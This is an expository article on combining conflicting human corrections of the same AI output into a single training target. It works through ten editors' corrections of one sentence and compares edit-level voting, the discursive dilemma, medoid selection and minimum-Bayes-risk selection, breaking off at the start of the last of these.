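# Combining conflicting human corrections of the same AI output into one training target

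## The problem, and one sentence corrected by ten people

People often correct what AI systems produce. A translator might fix a machine translation, or a programmer might keep half of a suggested function and rewrite the rest. Companies and researchers collect these corrections and train later models on them, because each correction shows where the output fell short and provides a replacement that at least one person found better.

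When several people correct the same output, they seldom produce the same text. Some of their changes can be combined, but others conflict. A model usually learns to give one answer to a given input, so someone has to turn the corrected texts into a single training target.

The *source text* is the AI output before anyone corrects it. An *editor* is a person who corrects it, often called an annotator, worker or user in studies. A *version* is the whole text after all of one editor's changes. The *training target* is whatever the model learns to produce, or to score highly, for a given input.

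### Why people correct AI outputs

According to *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), an editor may correct an error, resolve an ambiguity, complete missing information or bring the response closer to what the user meant. The paper also counts reading the response and confirming it unchanged as an outcome. What a user meant depends on the user, so two editors can change the same response in different ways without either making a mistake.

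Some editors are paid to correct model outputs and follow instructions. For *Beemo* (2024), a collection of machine-written texts with expert corrections, 25 annotators and two lead editors checked facts, removed things the model had made up, and improved style, coherence and fluency. Their guidelines recommended changing between 20% and 40% of a response, which leaves much to each editor's taste. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a lighter task at Meta, where people compared two outputs of a model that handles images and could also correct inaccuracies in the one they chose.

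Other editors are users trying to finish a job. GitHub, which sells the programming assistant Copilot, announced in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train models on data from individual subscribers unless they opted out. GitHub says the data include outputs that the user accepted or modified. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the code editor company Cursor, describes turning users' reactions into rewards for the company's coding model. One measure is whether the model's changes stay in the user's code.

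Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, wait until a programmer has moved on from the place where Tencent's code-completion model made a suggestion, then take the code that is now there. Another model trims this code to the piece the programmer needed at the time of the suggestion, and that piece becomes the single training target. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method relies on the assumption that a person responsible for the result will leave the right code behind.

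Support staff at Airbnb correct notes that a model writes during a customer's case. Airbnb researchers Wu, Zhao and colleagues observed in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) that some of these corrections reflect one person's preference or the needs of one case. They therefore trained only on pairs of original and corrected notes in which a reviewing model and human reviewers saw a clear improvement.

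In logs of this kind, one output normally has one editor, so conflicts arise between similar outputs, when two users correct the same phrasing in opposite ways. Translation research offers a simpler case, in which several people correct the same output. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had three professional translators per language correct the same machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. The researchers marked a span as a minor error if two of the three translators had changed it, and as a major error if all three had. Marking an error this way is easier than repairing it, because the mark is the same even when the three translators change the span in three different ways.

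### Three training signals in one correction

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares the three forms a correction can take in training. Here, *x* is the user's request and its context, *y* is the source text, and *y′* is an editor's version of that text.

The simplest form trains the model to imitate the corrected version, *y′*. Training raises log π(*y′* | *x*), where π(*y′* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to *y′* when it receives *x*. This does not use the source text.

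The edited version can also serve as the preferred text in a comparison, *y′* ≻ *y*. Training then makes *y′* more probable relative to *y*. As Misra and colleagues point out, this requires less work from the editor. A hurried user may only partly improve a text, and the result would be a poor example to imitate but still better than what the model wrote.

Finally, the amount of editing can count as a cost, *c* = Δ(*y*, *y′*), where Δ measures how much the editor changed. If the editor changes nothing (an "empty edit"), the cost is zero. A second model can learn to predict this cost, and the writing model then learns to produce texts with a low predicted cost. Misra and colleagues prove that the three forms have different trade-offs, which come up again with the methods that train on every correction.

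### Ten versions of one sentence

The running example comes from student writing, not an AI system. In *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) used 50 essays on genetic testing or social media by 25 students at the National University of Singapore, none of them native English speakers. Ten native speakers of British English corrected all 50. Two had been the official annotators of a 2014 competition in automatic grammar correction, one was Bryant, and the other seven were freelancers. For each error, they had to mark the smallest faulty stretch of the source text and supply a replacement.

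These editors were not correcting text for their own use, as a programmer does with a suggested function. The material is still useful because ten people corrected each of its 1,312 sentences under the same instructions. Bryant and Ng's poster for this work shows one sentence with all ten editors' corrections. The source sentence is: "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today."

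| Editor | Version | Verb | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Social media plays an important role in our lives today. | plays | deleted "vital" |
| A2 | Social media plays a vital role in our lives today. | plays | deleted "important" |
| A3 | Social media play a vitally important role in our lives today. | play | "vital" to "vitally" |
| A4 | Social media plays a vital role in our lives today. | plays | deleted "important" |
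| A5 | Social media plays a vital and important role in our lives today. | plays | added "and" |
| A6 | Social media plays a vitally important role in our lives today. | plays | "vital" to "vitally" |
| A7 | Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today. | left as it was | left as they were |
| A8 | Social media plays a vital, important role in our lives today. | plays | added a comma |
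| A9 | Social media is playing a vital important role in our lives today. | is playing | left as they were |
| A10 | Social media has been playing a vital role in our lives today. | left as it was | deleted "important" |

Six editors changed the verb to "plays", one to "play" and one to "is playing", and two left it alone. They agreed less about "vital important". Three deleted "important", two wrote "vitally important", one deleted "vital", one added "and", one added a comma, and two changed nothing. Eight of the ten changed the phrase, but no more than three made the same change.

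Only A2 and A4 produced the same text. In another sentence from the essays, which opens with "To put it in the nutshell", all ten versions differ. The editors also differed in how much they changed. Over the 50 essays, A1 made 5,560 edits and A7 made 2,391, which may explain why A1 changed the most words in this sentence and A7 changed none.

### Which edits can stand together

An *edit* is one local change in which an editor inserts, deletes or replaces a word or span. A2 made two edits, replacing "has been playing" with "plays" and deleting "important".

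Many edits by different people are compatible. Combining "is playing" from A9 with the deletion of "important" from A10 gives "Social media is playing a vital role in our lives today", a correct sentence that none of the ten people wrote.

Edits can also overlap. "Plays" and "is playing" replace the same three words, so only one can be used. A5's "and" and A8's comma delete nothing, but they still overlap because both go between "vital" and "important". A program that inserted both would have to guess their order, and neither editor wanted the two together.

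Computers can easily find overlapping corrections. When two programmers change the same file, their version control system, the software that tracks changes, automatically combines edits to different parts of the file and returns edits to the same part to a person as a conflict. *Merge-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models resolve such conflicts. *ArbESC+* (Alrehili and Alhothali, 2025) also filters out overlapping corrections when combining those of several grammar-correction programs for Arabic.

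But some edits conflict even though they change different words. A6 changed "vital" to "vitally" and A10 deleted "important", which together give "a vitally role". A1 deleted "vital" and changed "a" to "an" to fit "important", so combining A1's edits with A10's leaves "plays an role". Each deletion fixes the same redundancy, but only without the other.

Software has the same difficulty. In an example from *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (2024), one programmer renames the function `mult` to `multiply` while another adds a line that calls `mult`. The changes fall on different lines, so the standard tool Git combines them without reporting a conflict, and the new line calls a function that no longer exists under that name. *RefFilter* (2025) uses the term "semantic conflict" for changes that are correct separately but cause incorrect behavior when combined. Git can also report a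 conflict between compatible changes, such as when one programmer renames a variable and another changes its value on the same line, even though both changes could be applied in either order.

Editors correcting the same text change the same places most of the time. In *CLEME*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2023) studied the same essays with the same ten sets of corrections. They merged overlapping edits into chunks separated by unchanged text. When they set one editor aside and built the chunks from the other nine, about 91% of the remaining editor's edits fell inside a chunk that another editor had also changed.

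Ye and colleagues then asked three people to look at pairs of chunks from 1,000 sentences and judge whether the correction of one affected the correction of the other. Each person judged more than 90% of the pairs independent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine edits one at a time, but the judges' agreement with each other was modest (between 0.39 and 0.43 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect). The 90% figure also applies to chunks, not single edits. Dependences between neighbouring words, such as "vitally" and the word after it, tend to fall within a single chunk and so aren't counted. The share of compatible pairs could therefore well be lower among single edits.

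### Counting the distance between versions

Several methods need a number for how far apart two texts are. The usual one is *edit distance*, which a textbook chapter, *Regular Expressions, Tokenization, Edit Distance*, defines as the minimum number of operations that turn one text into the other. The operations are insertion, deletion and replacement, and the unit can be a letter, a word or a piece of a word. The counts below are in words, treat a comma as a word, and charge one for each operation. (The chapter's own worked example goes letter by letter and charges two for a replacement.)

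Deleting "has", "been" and "important" and replacing "playing" with "plays" turns the source text into A2's version. No shorter sequence of changes does this, so the distance is 4. A2 made only two edits, but one of them spans three words. Replacing "vital" with "vitally" and inserting "important" turns A2's version into A6's, a distance of 2.

A7's version is at distance 0 from the source text, A10's is at 1, A9's is at 2 and A1's is at 5. The other six are all at 4.

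These numbers show how much of the disagreement each training signal preserves. If the model learns from cost alone, A2, A3, A4, A5, A6 and A8 look alike, although they wrote five different texts. Comparisons keep the texts distinct but rank each one only against the source. Nine editors each supply a pair in which their version is preferred to the source text, A7 supplies none, and no pair shows whether "a vital role" is better than "a vitally important role". Imitation preserves all the disagreement, but it gives the model nine different targets for the same input, including the unchanged source text.

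### The competing views

One proposal is to vote on each edit separately and apply to the source text only those that enough editors made. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) does this with several corrections from a language model. Another proposal is to keep one existing version whole, either the most central one or the one by the most reliable editor. Choosing the most central version is close to the rule in *Minimum Bayes' Risk Decoding for System Combination of Grammatical Error Correction Systems* (2023), which picks the candidate with the lowest expected error when the other candidates are used in place of the true correction. Many developers train on every version without combining them first, so the averaging happens as training reduces the loss, its measure of error. Some researchers model each editor, or each group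 of editors, separately instead of producing a single target. Others use social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that turn many people's preferences or judgements into one decision, to ask which rule for combining the versions is fair or consistent. The last approach is to return the versions to the editors and have them agree on a common text.

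## Voting on each edit separately

Edit-level majority voting applies an edit to the source text only if enough editors made it. There are few good ways to fix a wrong verb form, so editors who notice one tend to make the same change, whereas typing errors and personal habits differ between editors. When several editors working separately make the same change, the most likely reason is that the change was needed.

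Requiring more votes for each edit keeps out more bad edits but also loses more good ones. Suppose that each of ten editors makes a needed correction with probability 0.6 and one particular needless change with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If an edit needs three votes, the needed correction passes in about 99% of cases and the needless change in 7%. If it needs six, the needless change passes in only about one in 6,800 cases, but the needed correction passes in only 63%.

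Automatic correctors show the same pattern. In *Learning to combine Grammatical Error Corrections* (2019), Kantor, Katz and colleagues compared a neural network's corrections with those of the commercial product Grammarly. They measured precision, the share of a system's corrections that match reference corrections written by human experts. In one broad category of replacements, precision was 0.17 for the network, 0.28 for Grammarly, and 0.67 for the corrections that both made. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe sampled eight corrections of each sentence from a single language model. Edits that appeared in more of the eight samples tended to match the reference more often.

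Voting on edits also lets editors make up for each other's omissions, since one person's punctuation can go into the same text as another's verbs. Omelianchuk, Liubonko and colleagues (2024), in *Pillars of Grammatical Error Correction*, estimated how much there is to gain from this. They took the outputs of seven correction systems and used the reference corrections to make nearly ideal choices among them. Their measure was F0.5, which combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of the reference corrections that a system finds:

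F0.5 = 1.25·*P*·*R* / (0.25·*P* + *R*)

The formula gives precision more weight, and researchers usually report the result on a scale from 0 to 100. On one standard set of learner sentences, choosing single edits scored 87.4 and choosing whole outputs scored 74.7. The gap was much smaller on the 50 essays that the running example comes from, where the scores were 87.2 and 84.2. These figures are upper limits, because the choices were made using the reference corrections, which a real method doesn't have.

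### The procedure

The input is a source text and *k* versions of it. The first four steps below follow Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, and the rule for overlaps comes from Omelianchuk and colleagues.

1. Compare each version with the source text and list its edits. This gives one set of edits per editor, *E*₁ to *E*ₖ.
2. Take the union of these sets, so that every edit that anyone made appears once.
3. For each edit *e* in the union, count the sets that contain it. The result, count(*e*), is the number of editors who made that edit.
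4. Keep the edits with count(*e*) ≥ τ, where the threshold τ is a whole number between 1 and *k*.
5. Apply the remaining edits to the source text, starting with the one that has the most votes. Skip any edit that overlaps one already applied.

Leaving a word unchanged counts as a vote for the source text, whether the editor approved of the word, missed the error or fixed it elsewhere in the sentence.

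The first step matters because two people can make the same correction and mark it differently. In an example that Bryant and Ng cite from translation research, some annotators marked only "go" as the error in "had go" and others marked the whole phrase, although all of them wanted "had gone". If the program counts the edits as people marked them, the votes for this correction are split between two edits. Most researchers therefore ignore the markings and use a program such as ERRANT to work out the edits from the finished texts.

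The program still has to decide how large an edit is. In the running example, changing "has been playing" to "plays" can count as one edit or as three: delete "has", delete "been", and replace "playing" with "plays". Suppose it counts as three edits and the threshold is seven votes. Seven editors deleted "has" and eight deleted "been", so both deletions pass. Only six wrote "plays" (A3 wrote "play"), so "playing" stays. The result is "Social media playing a vital important role in our lives today", which has no main verb, even though every edit applied had at least seven votes out of ten.

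### The example at three thresholds

If the change of verb counts as one edit, changing the verb to "plays" has six votes. Deleting "important" has three, and changing "vital" to "vitally" has two. Every other edit has one.

| Votes required | Edits that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | "plays" | Social media plays a vital important role in our lives today. |
| 3 | "plays", deletion of "important" | Social media plays a vital role in our lives today. |
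| 2 | "plays", deletion of "important", "vitally" | Social media plays a vitally role in our lives today. |

Requiring six votes, a strict majority of the ten editors, produces a sentence that nobody wrote. It keeps "vital important", which eight editors changed, because they fixed it in five different ways and no single fix got six votes. The made-up calculation above doesn't cover this case because it allows only one form of a needed correction. If eight in ten people fix a phrase and split evenly among five fixes, each fix has a probability of 0.16, and voting can hardly separate it from the needless change at 0.1.

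With three votes, the result is the sentence that A2 and A4 wrote. It reads well, but the rule that produced it is hardly a majority vote, since seven editors did not delete "important".

At two votes, the sentence becomes ungrammatical. The rule about overlaps doesn't catch the conflict between "vitally" and the deletion of "important", because the two edits come from different editors and affect different words.

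A threshold above half prevents this accident, because any two edits that pass must have at least one editor in common. If six of ten people made one edit and six made another, at least two people made both. (In general, two edits that each have τ votes from *k* editors share at least 2τ − *k* of them.) With a threshold of two or three votes out of ten, the edits may come from groups with no member in common. Even a high threshold does not help when an edit that passes depends on one that fails, which is how "Social media playing" came about.

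### The discursive dilemma

Philosophers and legal scholars know the six-vote result in another form. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The first judge believes there was a contract but no breach, the second believes there was a breach but no valid contract, and the third accepts both points. A vote on each point makes the defendant liable, since two of the three judges accept each one, but a vote on the verdict lets the defendant go because only the third judge thinks the defendant is liable.

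In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can all bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different condition. Each condition therefore wins a two-to-one majority, but all three employees oppose the plan.

Majority votes on linked questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. The ten corrections of "vital important" have the same structure.

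| Statement | Editors whose version agrees | Editors whose version disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| "vital" stays as it is | 7 | 3 |
| "important" stays as it is | 7 | 3 |
| nothing goes between the two words | 8 | 2 |
| the phrase stays as it is | 2 | 8 |

The first three statements together imply the fourth. A large majority of editors support each of the first three, but only A7 and A9 support the fourth. The eight editors who wanted a change each made exactly one, and their changes were spread across three places, so no place had a majority in favor of changing it.

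The problem extends beyond this one sentence. List and Pettit prove a theorem about groups that vote on linked propositions. They require the group's judgments to be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it also accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). A rule that gives all members equal weight and settles each proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition, cannot meet these requirements for every possible combination of rational members' judgments. Simple majority voting is the best-known rule of this kind.

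A group can avoid inconsistency by overruling the majority on one of the questions. In the court example, the judges can let their votes on the two points decide the verdict, or they can keep the majority's verdict and overrule the majority on one of the points. Voting on each edit is like the first option, because the votes on single words decide what happens to the phrase.

The second option would first decide whether to change the phrase, and then how. Eight of ten editors changed it, so it has to change, and the most common change is to delete "important". The result is "plays a vital role", the same as with a three-vote threshold, but without applying that low threshold to every other edit in the text. Someone still has to decide where the phrase begins and ends. List and Pettit's account also shows a drawback of this rule, which is that it overrides the seven editors who kept "important".

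The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes another family of solutions, called distance-based procedures, which compare complete sets of judgments and pick a consistent set as close as possible to the members' own. For texts, this amounts to choosing between whole versions.

### How often edits depend on each other

Such cases may be rare. The best evidence is a study by Ye and colleagues, in which three postgraduate linguistics students judged more than 90% of the pairs of chunks (merged overlapping edits) to be independent. If that figure holds, voting on each chunk separately should usually be safe.

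The reply works better for chunks than for single edits. In an example from Ye and colleagues, one editor changed a learner's phrase "the technologies were" to "technologies have" and another changed it to "technology has". Voting on the whole chunk selects one complete repair, which prevents the mix "technology have" that voting on single words could produce. In the running example, a chunk that covers "a vital important" gets three votes for "a vital", two for "a vitally important", two for no change and one for each of the other repairs. "A vital" wins, and "a vitally role" is never a candidate.

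Larger chunks can prevent the vote from combining one editor's verb with another's adjectives. A1 also changed the "a" directly after the verb, so a program that merges neighbouring edits as well as overlapping ones would treat "has been playing a vital important" as one chunk. A2 and A4 agree on how to repair that chunk, but the other eight editors each propose a different repair. The editors are then voting on nearly the whole sentence.

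The 90% share is also less reassuring for a long text, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chunks. Two chunks form one pair, and five form ten. If 9% of pairs are dependent and the dependences fall at random, about 61% of texts with five chunks contain at least one. They probably don't fall at random, and a dependent pair does no harm when both corrections pass or both fail. Still, the judges' figure is for pairs, and little can be inferred from it about how many finished texts would come out right.

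Ye and colleagues provide a second, indirect test. They built two variants of a score for correction systems. One compares a system's output with each editor's version separately and uses the best match, which treats the corrections in a version as belonging together. The other accepts a chunk if any editor corrected it that way, so it can credit a mixture of several people's work. They checked how well each variant's scores for 13 outputs matched human rankings.

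When the reference editors made only minimal corrections, the score that allows mixtures did slightly better than the score that keeps versions whole, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.81 for expert editors. When experts rewrote the sentences to sound fluent, the score that keeps versions whole did slightly better, 0.85 against 0.84. Editors who were not experts produced the same pattern with wider gaps. These differences are small and come from only 13 outputs, but they fit Ye and colleagues' expectation that fluent rewriting creates more dependence between corrections. On the ten-editor essays, the score that keeps versions whole did clearly better, 0.92 against 0.86, when the researchers averaged over sentences. The two scores did almost equally well when the researchers scored all the essays together.

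All of this concerns English grammar, and the judges saw pairs within one sentence. People who correct an AI system's answers also remove claims, reorder arguments and change the tone, and these changes can depend on each other across paragraphs. Suppose an answer has the heading "three causes" and lists them. Four of ten editors delete the first cause, three others delete the last, and all seven change "three" to "two". With a threshold of five votes, the new number passes but neither deletion does, so the heading "two causes" is followed by three. With a threshold of three, both deletions also pass, and only one cause remains under that heading. A threshold above seven leaves the answer unchanged, and of the lower thresholds, only a threshold of four happens to give a consistent text. Chunks don't prevent this problem, because the edits are far apart.

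Programmers face the same difficulty when one person renames a function and another adds a call to the old name, but they can run the combined program and see whether it fails. Prose has no equivalent test. One possible substitute is a language model that rates how natural the combined text sounds, which would surely give "a vitally role" a low rating.

Tang, Wu and Wu (2023), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Useful for Model Ensemble*, tried something similar with four systems that correct Chinese. They formed every combination of the suggested edits and kept the sentence to which a language model gave the highest probability. On one test set, the best result from this method was an F0.5 of 35.6, while a vote requiring agreement from three of the four systems reached 44.1. Two graduate students then read 200 of the selected sentences, and a third expert settled their disagreements. They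 accepted 91 as correct, against 80 from the best single system, so the F0.5 score had undervalued the method. But 21 of the fluent sentences had changed the writer's meaning, against 9 from the single system. For example, one writer had described falling in love with a classmate at first sight, and the edited sentence said that the classmate fell in love with the writer. A language model may be useful for rejecting broken combinations, but these results are evidence against using it to choose freely among the edits.

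### Votes among correction systems

Most experiments with edit voting use automatic systems as the voters. *Ensembling and Knowledge Distilling of Large Sequence Taggers for Grammatical Error Correction* (Tarnavskyi, Chernodub and Omelianchuk, 2022) provides an early comparison. For each word, its systems give a probability to every possible label, such as "keep", "delete" or "replace with *the*". The usual way to combine systems was to average these probabilities and take the best label. Tarnavskyi and colleagues instead let each system finish its corrections and then counted votes on the resulting edits.

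With three systems, voting scored 55.6 and averaging scored 54.3. After the researchers tuned both methods to be more cautious, the scores were nearly equal, at 57.9 and 57.8. Voting has the practical advantage of needing only the finished texts, so it can combine systems with different sets of labels. It can also combine corrections from people, who do not supply a probability with each one.

They also varied the number of votes an edit needed. With five systems, raising the threshold from one vote to five increased precision from 37% to 73% and reduced recall from 41% to 26%. F0.5 was highest at four votes and almost as high at three. Tarnavskyi and colleagues advise against accepting edits with a single vote, because conflicts between edits are then not settled by a majority. In the running example, A1's "an" could be accepted without A1's deletion of "vital", and the sentence would contain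 "plays an vitally".

Two years later, Omelianchuk and colleagues repeated the vote with seven stronger systems. They kept an edit if at least four systems made it. On the 50 student essays, the vote scored 71.8, against 67.9 for the best single system. On a second test set, it scored 81.4 against 74.4. They also trained a model to pick the best complete output, with a bonus for outputs that several systems produced. It scored slightly higher than the vote on the essays, at 72.1, but lower on the second set, at 78.6.

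Tarnavskyi and colleagues also used combined corrections as training targets. They combined three systems by averaging rather than voting, used them to correct many sentences from news articles and blogs, and trained a single system on the results. The best system trained this way scored 73.2 on the second test set, while their best voting ensemble scored 76.1. They point out that systematic errors in such data lower the quality of the model trained on it. Voting would have the same problem, because it removes mistakes that one voter makes but keeps those that most voters share.

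### Votes among samples from one model

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe used repeated answers from one language model instead of answers from different systems. They wanted to stop such models from over-correcting, or rewriting sentences that were already grammatical. They gave the model four worked examples and drew eight corrections of each sentence. They assumed that necessary corrections recur while stylistic changes vary, so they kept only the edits that enough of the eight samples shared.

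The researchers compared the vote with two other ways of getting an answer from the same model. In greedy decoding, the model writes one answer, always taking the most probable next piece of text. Minimum-Bayes-risk decoding keeps the one of the eight samples that agrees most with the others. Of the three English test sets, CWEB-G contains web text with few errors, BEA-2019 has more errors but still calls for minimal corrections, and JFLEG also rewards changes that make a sentence more fluent. They chose the threshold for each model on separate development data.

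| Test set | Model | Greedy F0.5 | Minimum-Bayes-risk F0.5 | Vote F0.5 | Votes required, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEB-G | gemma-2-9b-it | 33.0 | 33.1 | 42.7 | 8 |
| CWEB-G | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 22.8 | 36.9 | 8 |
| CWEB-G | Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 39.1 | 42.9 | 8 |
| BEA-2019 | gemma-2-9b-it | 59.5 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 8 |
| BEA-2019 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.0 | 52.1 | 63.1 | 6 |
| BEA-2019 | Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 66.2 | 68.7 | 7 |
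| JFLEG | gemma-2-9b-it | 70.8 | 70.3 | 68.5 | 2 |
| JFLEG | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.4 | 3 |
| JFLEG | Qwen3-8B | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 1 |

On the two sets that call for minimal corrections, the vote beat both alternatives with all three models. On JFLEG, voting lowered F0.5 by about two points for two models and raised it by about one for Llama. This comparison puts voting at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers had chosen the JFLEG thresholds to maximise GLEU, a different score that counts short sequences of words shared with the reference. By GLEU, the vote and greedy decoding were nearly level for gemma and Qwen. The JFLEG thresholds were low because good stylistic changes come in many forms, so any rule that requires agreement loses most of them.

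Results in other languages mostly follow the same pattern. Voting raised the scores for Hindi and Ukrainian, where the reference corrections change about one word per sentence. It lowered all three models' scores for German, where the corrections change nearly three words per sentence. Czech is an exception, since voting helped even though its sentences need more than two changes each.

The gains on minimal corrections come with a loss of recall, which F0.5 understates because it gives more weight to precision. On CWEB-G, the vote raised Llama's precision from 19.8% to 37.9% but cut its recall from 61.5% to 33.1%, so almost half of the errors that the model had corrected before went uncorrected. On BEA-2019, Llama's gain of nine points shrinks to less than two if precision and recall count equally. A company that wants its model to leave good sentences alone may accept this, but the vote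 is a poor choice for one that collects corrections because its outputs contain too many errors.

Some of the improvement also comes from removing text that isn't part of any correction. The models sometimes added remarks, such as an introduction to the corrected sentence, or continued with unrelated text. These additions differ from sample to sample, so the vote removes them. This probably explains much of Llama's rise in GLEU on JFLEG from 36.2 to 58.5, since its F0.5 there rose by only one point. With voting, a model that other researchers had already trained to avoid over-correction gained 1.3 points on BEA-2019 and nothing on CWEB-G.

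The voters in this experiment were eight samples from one model. They share everything the model has learned, including its habits, so their votes can't be treated like those of eight people. In one example that Goto and colleagues print, at least four of Llama's eight samples changed "travelling" to the American "traveling", although the British spelling is correct. Such agreement shows that the model is confident, and confident edits are often right. Agreement between people who learned to write in different places is better evidence that the text needed the change, though editors who follow the same guidelines share habits too.

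People also agree less than the samples did. On CWEB-G, the best threshold was eight out of eight for every model in the table. In the running example, no edit has more than six votes out of ten, so requiring unanimity would leave the source text unchanged. Samples are also easier to get than human edits. Goto and colleagues found little benefit in drawing more than eight samples, but few outputs have even three human editors.

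The thresholds in the table came from development data with reference corrections. To set a threshold for human edits the same way, a developer would need reference corrections for some of the disputed texts, and would first have to decide whose corrections to use.

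## Choosing one whole version

Voting on single edits can produce "a vitally role" because the edits come from people who never saw each other's changes. An editor makes each change with their other changes in mind, as A1 did when writing "an" to fit "important". A developer who adopts one person's whole version keeps all the edits that depend on each other, even in distant paragraphs, without having to find them. But the developer loses every good edit that this person did not make.

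A theorem supports this intuition. Endriss and Grandi (2014), in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*, study groups whose members each answer yes or no to several linked questions. A constraint determines which combinations of answers are acceptable, as grammar does for edits. Grandi (2013), in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, a talk on the same work, presents the theorem that a rule for combining answers is certain to satisfy every constraint that all members' answers satisfy if and only if it always returns one member's complete answers. The rule may pick a different member each time.

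Any method that mixes versions therefore violates some constraint that every editor respects. But the theorem covers all conceivable constraints, including many that no language has, so a mixing method may still be safe for most English sentences. The theorem also doesn't help in choosing among the editors' versions, since even one drawn at random would satisfy every constraint they share.

### The most central version

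One way to choose is to take the version that is closest to all the others. This is the *medoid*, the existing version with the smallest total distance to the rest. For versions *v*₁ to *v*ₙ and a distance *d*, it is

*v*\* = argmin over *v* in {*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ} of Σᵢ *d*(*v*, *v*ᵢ)

The table gives the totals, in word-level edit distance, for the ten versions that Bryant and Ng collected.

| Version | Editor | Total distance to the other nine |
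|---|---|---|
| plays a vital role | A2, A4 | 21 |
| plays a vitally important role | A6 | 23 |
| plays a vital and important role | A5 | 25 |
| plays a vital, important role | A8 | 25 |
| is playing a vital important role | A9 | 27 |
| play a vitally important role | A3 | 28 |
| plays an important role | A1 | 29 |
| has been playing a vital important role | A7 | 32 |
| has been playing a vital role | A10 | 35 |

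A2's distances to the other versions total 21: 0 to A4, 2 each to A1, A5, A6 and A8, 3 each to A3, A9 and A10, and 4 to A7. No version has a lower total, so "Plays a vital role" is the medoid, and it is a good sentence.

A central version isn't necessarily a good one. The version at the top of this table happens to be both, but the rest of the ranking is a less reliable guide to quality. A1's sentence has nothing wrong with it, but it ranks below A9's, which still contains "vital important". A10 improved the source text by deleting one word and ended up with a higher total than A7, who changed nothing.

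The method needs at least three editors. With two versions, each is equally far from the other, so the totals are always tied.

### A text that nobody wrote

The formula does not require the winner to be an existing version. The *median text* is the one, among all possible texts, with the smallest total distance to all the versions. In the running example it is "Social media plays a vital important role in our lives today", with a total distance of 18. A search over all possible texts would therefore return this sentence rather than any editor's version.

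No text has a lower total. If A1 is paired with A7, A5 with A10, A2 with A9, A3 with A4, and A6 with A8, the distances within the pairs are 5, 5, 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 18. By the triangle inequality, any text's distances to the two members of a pair add up to at least the distance between them, so its total across all five pairs is at least 18.

The median text is the same text that edit-level majority voting produced with a threshold of six votes, so it has the same fault. It leaves "vital important" unchanged, although eight editors changed it, because this keeps the text only one word away from seven of their versions. Deleting "important" would bring it one word closer to A2, A4 and A10 but one word further from A3, A5, A6, A7, A8 and A9.

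Suppose *C* of *n* editors repair a phrase, each repair is one word away from the original, and different repairs are two words apart. The original phrase is then a total of *C* words away from the editors' versions. A repair that *s* editors made is a total of 2(*C* − *s*) + (*n* − *C*) words away, where the first term comes from editors who repaired the phrase differently and the second from those who left it alone. This total is smaller than *C* only if *s* is more than *n*/2, so the error stays unless more than half of all the editors make the same repair.

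Choosing only among existing versions does not always prevent this fault. The medoid avoids it here because no editor wrote "plays" and left the adjectives unchanged. If A9 had written "plays" instead of "is playing", A9's version would have been the medoid, with a total distance of 16 against 19 for A2's.

Something close to this does happen in the other sentence from the essays, which opens with "To put it in the nutshell". The medoid is A7's version, with a total of 36 if capital letters are ignored. A7 changed only one word, "the" to "a" before "nutshell". Six of the ten editors also changed "have the obligation", but in three different ways, and the medoid leaves the phrase as it was.

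Measuring distance by phrase instead of by word can help. If two versions differ by 1 when their verbs differ and by another 1 when their adjective phrases differ, the number of words no longer matters. "Plays a vital role" then has a total of 11 and "plays a vital important role" has 12, so the better sentence has the lower total even in a search over all texts. Leaving the phrase alone no longer produces a version close to every repair. As with voting on chunks, someone has to decide where each phrase begins and ends.

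The medoid's total distance to the editors' versions is at most twice the median text's. Grandi proves the equivalent bound for yes/no answers, with distance measured as the number of questions answered differently. There, the medoid is Endriss and Grandi's average-voter rule, and its total is at most twice that of the best acceptable combination of answers, which is much harder to compute. The proof also works for edit distance. The medoid's total is at most the average of the versions' totals. That average is at most twice the median text's total, because going from one version to another by way of the median text is at least as long as going directly. In the running example, the medoid's total is 21, the average is 26.6, and twice the median text's total is 36. The bound is about how well a text represents the editors, which can differ from how good the text is. In this example, the median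 text is more representative than the medoid but worse.

Grandi's talk also covers a rule that first holds a separate vote on each question and then returns the version closest to the result. This can favor a very small group. In an example with 23 voters and five questions, the rule picks a set of answers that only two voters gave, with a total distance of 65. The average-voter rule picks a set that ten voters gave, with a total distance of 48. In the running example, the separate-vote rule produces a tie between A2, A4, A5, A6 and A8, whose versions are all one word away from the six-vote text.

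### Minimum-Bayes-risk selection

The medoid is a special case of *minimum-Bayes-risk selection*, which picks the candidate with the best expected score when the correct answer is uncertain:

*c*\* = argmax over *c* in *C* of Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *R*(*c*, *v*ᵢ)

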